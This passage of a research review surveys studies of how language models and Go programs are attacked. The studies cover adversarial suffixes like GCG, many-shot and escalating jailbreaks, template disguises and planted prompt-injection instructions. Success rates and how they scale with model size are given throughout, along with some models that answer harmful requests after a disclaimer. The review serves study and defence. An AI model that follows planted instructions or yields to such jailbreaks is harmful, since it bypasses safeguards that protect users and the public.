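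Someone who learns that a ring is in danger when its liberties run out can apply this to rings of any shape, without seeing all the combinations. The researchers say that even a novice can easily learn the defence. KataGo's training seems to have corrected its judgement of particular rings without teaching it the general rule. The evidence best fits two causes acting together: self-play creates the weakness, and adversarial training corrects it only in positions similar to its examples.

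The gift attack needs a separate explanation, because it involves no ring. The commenter who gave up the convolution theory suggested that the gift and atari attacks place the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to notice. The search may then explore the dangerous line so little that it finds the problem only after a very large number of visits. That would be consistent with how both attacks weaken with more search, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

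### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. One way is latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the signals inside the network until it makes a mistake, then train it to withstand such disturbances. They don't have to find a complete strategy that wins real games. Another possibility is to help programs learn more from each attack, so that training against one kind of ring also helps them against the others. Tseng and colleagues had no ready method for this, although their results suggest that this ability to generalize is what KataGo lacks most.

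Other methods change whom the program plays. In policy-space response oracles, a program builds up a population of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of those already in it. A strategy that wins by exploiting a weakness stays in the population, and later strategies have to deal with it. The DeepNash program instead aims directly for an approximate Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. It has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible lines of play than Go. Either method might find attacks like the cyclic one and train the program to resist them without human help, but the researchers did not try them on Go.

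The researchers also mention defences that update the program while someone is trying to attack it. All their adversaries trained against a frozen copy, and a program that keeps changing would be harder to study. Such updates might protect a program that people can reach only through a company's servers, but they would do less for KataGo, which anyone can download and attack in private.

### KataGo since 2024

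KataGo has become considerably stronger since these tests. In May 2024 its developers introduced a larger network design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software could not yet run it. Outside contributors supplied more strong networks in March and April 2026, according to KataGo's training site. By July the project had produced 944 networks and more than 95 million training games.

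The developers have also moved towards transformers. In May, KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced experimental support for training them. According to *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, KataGo then released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. Fewer misreadings in ordinary games would improve average-case performance, but the vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that the new design alone removes the weakness to rings.

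Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a publicised match in July 2026, but he didn't use an attack of this kind. He won by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. In the deciding game he avoided complicated fighting and protected his initial lead. The match is evidence of how large a handicap the best human needs, but it didn't test KataGo against an opponent trained to exploit it.

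The May 2024 results remain the most informative on that point. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still mentions adversarial policies as ways to exploit KataGo, but it cites earlier research for this and does not test newer networks. KataGo's release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 list no change aimed at cyclic attacks. This is weak evidence either way, because Wu made his repairs through the training positions, not the program's code. Some users still run the older network design. For example, *CheatBench* (September 2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents cheat, paired a recent version of KataGo with a network of the same size and type as those that lost to the gift and larger-ring attacks.

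## Are larger language models harder to attack?

The Go programs that researchers attacked differed in many ways at once, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of size. Language models are better suited to testing this because developers release families of models that differ in size and little else. Within these families, larger models are often, but not always, harder to attack. Size helps most clearly when developers also train the models to resist attack. Larger models are more vulnerable to some prompt injections.

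### Early evidence

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to red-team Anthropic's models by trying to provoke harmful answers. The models had 2.7 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion parameters and came in four types. One was a plain language model, and another had a prompt full of examples of good behaviour. A third generated 16 answers each time and returned the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give answers that people prefer.

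Across nearly 39,000 attacks, the RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other three types of model showed a flat trend. But this result depends on how the researchers measured harm. They used the scoring model's rating of the worst answer in each conversation, and the RLHF models had already been trained to earn good ratings from such a model. When the attackers rated their own success, no type showed a clear trend with size. Those ratings were noisy too, since reviewers who reread the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that human feedback works better on larger models, but no evidence that size helps without human feedback.

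Also in 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, chosen from 99 entries. One winner was a prompt-injection task, in which the model has to repeat or capitalise a series of sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. After several ordinary examples, the model is given a sentence containing a command, such as "list the seven dwarves". The injection succeeds if the model starts naming dwarves instead of capitalising the command.

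Models improved at this task until their training compute reached about $10^{21}$ operations, and beyond that every series of models got worse. Probably the smallest models could not do the task at all, the middle-sized ones copied the pattern, and the largest were able to follow the planted command and did so. The series with the worst results at large scale included Anthropic's RLHF models, the type that had become harder to red-team with size.

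The contest scored this task by loss, which depends on the probability a model assigns to the correct next word. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, even though the model would probably answer wrongly in both cases. Part of the decline may therefore be growing confidence in the same mistake.

Larger models reversed many of the contest's other trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as the models grew and then recovered. Prompt injection was one of four tasks on which it kept falling. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on prompt injection also recovered, but the largest model still did little or no better than a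 model with 1 billion parameters.

### A test across three orders of magnitude

Three or four model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe and colleagues tested a much wider range. They published early results in July 2024, and the full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It covers ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

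The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its final layer with one that chooses between two labels, and then trained it on 20,000 examples of one task. There were six such tasks:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
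- which of two words is longer

They defined attack success as the share of examples that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. This measure leaves out examples the model got wrong to begin with, so a lack of capability doesn't count as a lack of robustness. On several tasks, the models differed little in capability anyway. For example, the smallest Pythia model identified 98% of unaltered emails correctly and the largest 99%.

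All three attacks added a short string to the end of the text. The simplest tried random tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Another, GCG, used the model's gradients to select which token to replace next. The third, BEAST, needs no gradients. It built the string one token at a time and kept the candidates that came closest to causing a mistake.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but no more robust on spam, and size had no clear benefit on helpfulness.

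Where size did help, the gains were slow. In his October 2024 talk about the earlier results, Gleave said that attack success on the spam task had fallen from around 90% to around 10% as models grew a thousandfold. The attacker's odds of success fell from 9:1 to 1:9, a factor of 81, which is an average factor of only about 4.3 for each tenfold increase in size. The gains were also uneven. In the final study, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

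In a seventh task, closer to ordinary jailbreaking, the researchers gave harmful requests to the chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 and counted how often GCG overcame a refusal. Robustness rose steadily with size. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which the chatbots had received and the classifiers had not, but they did not test the same chatbots without that training.

### How much depends on luck

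Some of the irregularity in these trends is due to chance. Howe and colleagues built classifiers from copies of the same Pythia model saved at slightly different points near the end of its training, and the classifiers varied widely in robustness. This variation could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which are robust.

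Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the role of chance more directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, which developers had trained on 25 mixtures of text, with three separate runs per mixture. They separately gave two copies of each model the same safety training, then tested all 150 copies on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies from the same original run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.81 for copies from different runs on the same text. In pairs of models from different runs, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates was most effective against both in just 27% of cases.

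The models also differed in how often they failed overall. The mixture of text accounted for about 49% of this variation, the training run for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for 19%. Most studies of size test only one model at each size, so a single rise or fall in vulnerability from one size to the next may be due to chance in training.

### What more attack compute buys

The attacker's side of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* is much more regular. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

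$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. The fraction on the left is the attacker's odds of success, so ten times as much computation multiplies the odds by $10^a$. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and the attack starts with a 1% success rate. Ten times the computation raises the rate to about 9%, and a hundred times raises it to about 50%. Nothing in this formula makes an attack stop improving, so a low success rate at one budget gives no assurance about a larger budget.

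Attacking a larger model always takes more compute in absolute terms, because the attacker has to run the model at every step. To separate this effect from real resistance, the researchers divided the compute used in each attack by the compute used to train the model. By this measure, larger models usually still took more compute to attack, and extra compute often helped the attacker less. However, when BEAST attacked spam classifiers, extra compute helped it more against larger models in both families. With Qwen2.5, attackers needed a similar number of steps at every size, so larger models took more compute to attack mostly because they took more compute to run.

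### Adversarial training at different sizes

The researchers then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved, so these classifiers largely avoided the loss of ordinary performance seen in image classifiers and KataGo.

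Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds, so they were more sample-efficient. But each example takes more computation to process on a larger model. Using fewer examples did not offset this, so larger models needed more computation overall. Howe and colleagues point out that sample efficiency matters most when attacked examples are hard to get, for instance when people have to write them.

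Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the team's public data to measure the trade-off. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as

$$C \propto N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defensive computation. Since each example costs about ten times as much to process, this implies that it learns the defence from about 40% as many examples. Training a Pythia model in the first place costs ten times as much when the model is ten times larger, so the defence takes up a shrinking share of the total budget. This is good news for defenders who already plan to build large models, but it gives no reason to choose a large model just for its robustness.

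The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the attacks used in training grew stronger more quickly for the largest Pythia model than for the smallest. They followed a fixed schedule that lasted five rounds for the largest model and 60 for the smallest. By the fifth round, the largest was training on attacks of 64 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 13. This might explain some of the larger models' apparent speed.

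Defences also have to work against attacks that were not part of the training. Classifiers of all sizes that had trained against GCG became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack, and size made little difference to how well the protection carried over. When training used only random tokens and the test used GCG, smaller models gained more. (The early results had pointed the other way, but in a test with a much weaker version of GCG.)

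Size gave a clearer advantage when the attacker moved the string. The classifiers had trained on strings at the end of the text. When the string appeared 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The larger models had evidently learned something more general than "ignore the last few tokens". No model was reliably protected when the string appeared at the start, though the team ran that test only once because it was expensive.

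### The offence-defence slope

If defenders spend more on training, how much more must attackers spend to keep up? For each model, the researchers compared the computation $D$ that had gone into adversarial training with the computation $A$ that an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes they drew a straight line through the results, which corresponds to

$$A = cD^{s}$$

The exponent $s$ is the slope of the line. If it is 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the compute needed for an attack. If it were 0.5, for example, ten times the defence compute would force the attacker to use only $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, times as much. The defender would need a hundredfold increase to make attacks require ten times the compute.

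The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size in the study, so attackers could maintain their success rate while increasing their compute more slowly than defenders. This was worse for defenders than the earlier results, which Gleave had described in his talk as roughly proportional. He had also said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments needs more compute for every input. In the final study, the slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

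The hope for defenders lies in the constant $c$. Dividing both sides of the formula by $D$ gives

$$\frac{A}{D} = cD^{s-1}$$

With a slope below 1, this ratio falls as the defender uses more compute on any one model. But $c$ was higher for larger models, so their attackers needed more compute relative to the defender. Larger models take more compute to run, but this affects both sides, so it does not fully explain the increase. If $c$ keeps rising with size quickly enough to outweigh the fall in the second factor, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

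This is an extrapolation from simple classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* presents it as conditional on the trend continuing. The defence was also basic. Commercial developers add filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and more efficient ways of finding training examples might improve the slope. But the attackers could only insert short strings. They could not rephrase a request or argue with the model, and the same slopes might not apply if they could do either.

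### Jailbreaks within newer model families

Later comparisons tested chatbots with a wider range of attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation it took to jailbreak three sizes of Qwen2.5 on half of a set of harmful requests. Besides GCG, the attacks included a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and a collection of ready-made templates that disguise it.

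| Attack | Compute to reach 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success within ten attempts, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% to 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% to 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% to 94% |

*Compute is in trillions of operations, averaged over the requests.*

The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold, but much of the increase again comes from running a larger model, because the attack runs its target more than a hundred times at each step. The fall in GCG's success rate is better evidence of real resistance. The other two attacks barely lost any effectiveness. This fits Gleave's guess that scale would help more against odd-looking strings than against jailbreaks that work through meaning, and an attacker can choose whichever method takes less compute.

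Changes in training mattered more than this 14-fold change in size. The same researchers tested four versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. Within ten attempts, the templates always worked on the version from before chatbot training. They worked 50% of the time after the first stage of chatbot training, 67% after a second stage based on people's preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) similarly found that models with only the first stage were usually 10% to 40% more robust than models that also had the second. Size had almost no correlation with average attack success across the small models in that study. However, larger models were up to 20% more vulnerable to attacks that worked through meaning, which the researchers attribute to the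 models' better grasp of the disguised request.

Size seems to help more once models become much larger. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) put the same 400 harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates and sent them to 12 models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

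Those rates are for one attempt per request. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 12.6% would rise to about 74% after ten attempts, so a persistent attacker might soon succeed against even the largest Qwen2.5 model. The models also differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed form and the large ones through commercial services, with different settings for sampling words. The automatic judge was least reliable on the small models, but the gap remained when Pal discounted every incoherent answer.

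In other families, larger models are no harder to attack than smaller ones, and sometimes easier. Pal reports that HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and that another team found GCG's success rate rose with size in models derived from DeepSeek, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of test prompts at 1 billion parameters and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. Differences in safety training between families may explain much of the disagreement, because size will look protective if a developer gives its larger models more careful safety training.

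### Prompt injection and safety filters

Newer comparisons of prompt injection partly support the Inverse Scaling Prize result. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank documents by how well they answer a search query. Text planted in a document can push it up the list. In most settings, larger models were easier to manipulate. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size in Gemma 3 but irregularly in Qwen3, whose smallest model failed 99.9% of the time in one setting. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found no steady trend in Qwen2.5. Among the models that could do the underlying task reliably, attack success rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy succeeded only 27.1% of the time.

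A planted instruction works only if the model understands and follows it, so better instruction-following can make a model more vulnerable until it also learns whose instructions to ignore. The survey of scaling trends in Canale reports a related weakness: when a long prompt is full of bad examples, larger models need fewer of them before they follow them.

Size has not reliably protected the models that check other models either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, the kind that FAR.AI worried a model in training might exploit. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than the 1-billion and 8-billion ones, and an attack that inserts extra sentences worked better as size increased. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters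 that flag harmful prompts. Google's ShieldGemma was 62.4% accurate with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 was 59.9% accurate with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. These differences could be due as much to the training run as to size, because each family had only two or three sizes and one trained copy of each.

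## Why does a longer context make some attacks stronger?

Context length has also grown with scale, and a longer context can directly help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a language model could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. A little over a year later, some models could take in a million or more. Users could now give a model several novels at once, and attackers could try methods that had failed in short prompts.

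*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes one such method. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. With enough exchanges, the model tends to continue the pattern and comply.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without retraining. For example, given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word. Like CLIP's ability to read, in-context learning makes a model both more useful and easier to attack.

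### From five examples to 256

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They asked all five models yes-or-no questions to see whether the models would express psychopathic attitudes. They also gave Claude 2.0 requests that break commercial developers' usage policies, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults.

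The attack did not work at all with five examples, by their account, and worked consistently with 256. How quickly it took hold depended on the task. All five models gave psychopathic answers nearly 100% of the time after about 128 examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after only about eight examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. Harmful requests took longer:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
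|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

*Share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered, from Anil and colleagues.*

The longest of these prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate had not levelled off at that length. Some members of the team repeated the attack with separately written code on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests, while the best attack HarmBench's creators had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 2%.

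The basic attack required API access, which AI companies sell to programmers, because chat services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert made-up assistant replies.

### The power law

Success rates reveal little while nearly every attempt is failing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers, which can rise well before the model starts to give them. The results followed a power law:

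$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the harmful answer after $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many requests. The left-hand side is the negative log-probability, which is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The constant $C$ sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly more examples make it more likely. The curve approaches $K$ as $n$ grows without limit. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

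With the illustrative values $C = 10$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $K = 0$, the negative log-probability is $10/\sqrt{n}$. With four examples it is 5, so the probability of the harmful answer is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Each time the number of examples quadruples, the negative log-probability halves, so the probability rises to about 8% with 16 examples, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256. Someone who tested this model with at most four examples would see almost no harmful answers and might conclude that it was safe.

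The fitted values for real requests are harder to interpret. A harmful answer may be several paragraphs long, so any exact wording is extremely improbable, and the negative log-probabilities ran into the hundreds. These values show the trend but don't measure how often the model complies in some form.

### Why harmless tasks follow the same law

Anil and colleagues found that in-context learning also followed power laws on six harmless tasks, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. They tested the model that Anthropic later trained into the chatbot Claude 2.0. They took the similarity as evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism.

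They also worked out how a power law could arise in a simplified model. Suppose the network condenses each example into a list of numbers, and one component averages these lists to work out what the task is. Each list combines a signal common to all the examples with noise that differs from one to the next. Averaging $n$ lists shrinks the noise to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its original size. To a first approximation, noise in one direction raises the chance of success as much as noise in the opposite direction lowers it, so these effects cancel. The largest effect that remains depends on the square of the noise, which gives

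$$p_n \approx p_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $p_n$ is the average chance of success with $n$ examples, $p_\infty$ is its eventual level and $c$ is a constant. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the examples are harmful. But it always gives an exponent of 1, and Anil and colleagues left for later research whether real models work this way.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the examples as evidence instead. A model that has seen many kinds of text has to infer which kind it is reading now, and each example of a compliant assistant makes it likelier that the next reply will be compliant too. In the simplest version, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor $r$:

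$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \text{starting odds} \times r^n$$

If the starting odds of harmful behaviour are one to a million and each example doubles them, the odds are about even after 20 examples. If safety training made the starting odds a thousand times lower, an attacker would need only about ten more examples. Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chatbot training. Training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples could still bring the behaviour back.

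Under the power law, a defence that raises $C$ multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, whereas under the simple Bayesian formula, worse starting odds add a fixed number of examples. Existing data can't settle which account is right. Arora and colleagues fitted their full formula, the power law and two other curves to seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and most differences in fit were not statistically significant. Any prediction far beyond the tested number of examples is therefore uncertain.

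### Do larger models need fewer examples?

If the attack depends on in-context learning, models that learn better from examples should be easier to attack. Anil and colleagues tested five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and they had larger exponents. In the illustration above, a modest increase in the exponent $\alpha$, from 0.5 to 0.6, cuts the number of examples needed for a 54% probability from 256 to about 100.

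This is some of the most direct evidence that scale can make a model easier to attack, but it is hard to check. The paper labels the models only from "tiny" to "huge", so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much vulnerability changes with a tenfold increase in parameters. It also gives no error bars, and Chang and colleagues found with other jailbreaks that results can differ widely between training runs.

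An older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, complicates the result. On two harmless tasks, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted the data. Larger models did better from the start but did not learn faster from further examples. But the formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. The evidence that larger models need fewer examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always learn faster from each one.

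Arora and colleagues found a related effect in tiny models, with at most 114 million parameters, trained on artificial data. Larger models needed more additional training to stop examples in the prompt from reviving an unwanted behaviour. If the same is true of commercial models, developers would have to increase safety training as their models grow to keep the same level of protection.

### Training against the attack

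Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few harmful examples, but it did not lower the exponent $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. They tried supervised training, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ largely unchanged.

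In the illustration, doubling $C$ from 10 to 20 raises the number of examples needed for a 54% probability from 256 to 1,024. That might be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But windows grew about 250-fold between early 2023 and 2024, and combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak can undo part of the gain. Anthropic concluded that this training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Lowering the exponent would be a much better defence. If $\alpha$ fell from 0.5 to 0.25 with $C$ still at 10, the attacker would need 65,536 examples for the same probability.

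Meta reported more success later in 2024. It trained its Llama 3 models on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely despite unsafe examples earlier in the prompt. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples.

Outside tests were less reassuring. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. (Nina Panickssery had also worked on the original study.) With up to 48 examples, the model gave inappropriate answers to between 21% and 46% of harmful requests, depending on the set of requests and the judge. It insulted users at least 96% of the time. Meta used different requests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

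Ackerman and Panickssery then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing attacks that end in a proper reply. Afterwards, at least 96% of its answers to the longest attacks were appropriate. The slope of the power law became much flatter, and on some sets of requests it disappeared. The model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. These results are evidence that a model can resist bad examples without losing its ability to learn from examples.

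Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their training's success in flattening the slope, which Anthropic's training had not done, to the variety of their data, which included attacks with disguised labels for the two speakers. Length may also have mattered, because Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times as long as those in their training data, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as the ones they tested. Ackerman and Panickssery's results therefore don't show that the protection extends to much longer prompts. On one set of requests some slope remained, and they projected that harmful answers would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context they worked with, but only about 3% of a million-token window.

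### Examples or sheer length?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, doubt that the attack always depends on harmful examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, filled with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges or meaningless text. The length of the prompt affected success more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless text could be effective, especially against larger models. As prompts grew longer, success typically rose, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length.

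Unlike the prompts in the original study, most of these opened with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. So the long text may have made the models more likely to obey the opening instruction by weakening the effect of their safety training, rather than by teaching them to comply.

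A test of Llama 3.1 8B before its chatbot training suggests that both explanations are partly true. At that stage, harmful examples made the model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not, as Anil and colleagues would predict. After chatbot training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones than before. Training that targets harmful examples may therefore not solve a separate problem with long prompts, and a filter that looks for harmful examples would miss attacks that use harmless ones.

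### Changing the prompt

A developer who runs a model as a service can also alter a prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tried this on Claude 2.0 with attacks of 205 examples, which succeeded on 61% of requests in the deception category without any alteration. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered the rate to 2%. The researchers did not measure whether the warning made the model less helpful with ordinary requests.

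Another defence is to remove the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that invented exchanges no longer look like a real conversation. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, this alone stopped nearly all harmful answers to harmful requests, though it worked much less well against insults. They suspect that some of this protection came from the small model failing to interpret the attacker's substitute markers. A more capable model might interpret them correctly, which would weaken the defence.

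The added text appears to protect the model much more when it comes at the end of the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example of a refusal to attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request. This may explain the earlier result from Claude 2.0, where refusals at the start reduced the attack's success only a little, but a warning at both the start and the end reduced it a lot.

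Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary version of harmful training. They tracked the model's internal activity on one harmful request as they increased the number of examples before it from 1 to 16. The activity moved step by step from a region typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests. In their mathematical account, each example acts like a small training update, and a refusal at the end acts like an update in the opposite direction. The account relies on an approximation that holds only when the updates are small, so the experiments are better evidence for the defence than the theory is.

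The defence had little effect on the models' performance on ordinary tasks. However, the four attacks in the main tests all predate the defence, so an adaptive attack may not have such a low success rate.

### Are current models still vulnerable?

The original attack has become much less effective against leading models, but Chen and colleagues found that it still succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. With 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, and its success rate against both models rose with the number of examples. It worked more often against small open models, succeeding 39.5% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B and 63.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, though the paper is inconsistent about how many examples were used for those figures.

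In this comparison the leading models were harder to attack than the small ones, whereas Anil and colleagues found the opposite within the Claude 2.0 family. The two results are compatible, because Anil and colleagues tested one developer's models before it had an effective defence. Chen and colleagues compared models from several developers who had known about the attack for some time, and better defences could easily outweigh any extra vulnerability that comes with size.

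Attackers also have more effective ways to use the context. One is to start with an innocent conversation and escalate gradually. Chen and colleagues found that this worked 46% or 100% of the time against GPT-4o, and 57% or 89% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the set of requests. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4, likewise concludes that safety training has hardened frontier models against plain lists of harmful examples but not against prompts that present the task in a different form.

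These figures come from models that are no longer the newest, and we can't tell from them how the improvement came about. Developers may have lowered the exponent, in which case longer prompts should add little risk. If they have only raised the constant, the attack could become effective again as context windows grow. To find out which happened, researchers would need measurements at many prompt lengths, like those Anil and colleagues made on Claude 2.0.

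## Do attacks found on one model work on larger ones?

Transfer, in which an attack built on one model works on another, can also test whether capability removes weaknesses. If it does, an attack built on a small model should fail on a much larger one. A success shows that the larger model still has the weakness. A failure is less informative, because the larger model may be robust or may just require a different attack, as was probably true of the other Go programs that lost a few percent of their games to the adversary built for KataGo.

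### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, the attack that adds odd-looking text to a request, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They optimised short strings on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from two open families, Vicuna and Guanaco. Strings made on the smaller Vicuna model nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. They then tried their strings on commercial models, using 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the optimisation.

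| Target | Request alone | At least one of four strings works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

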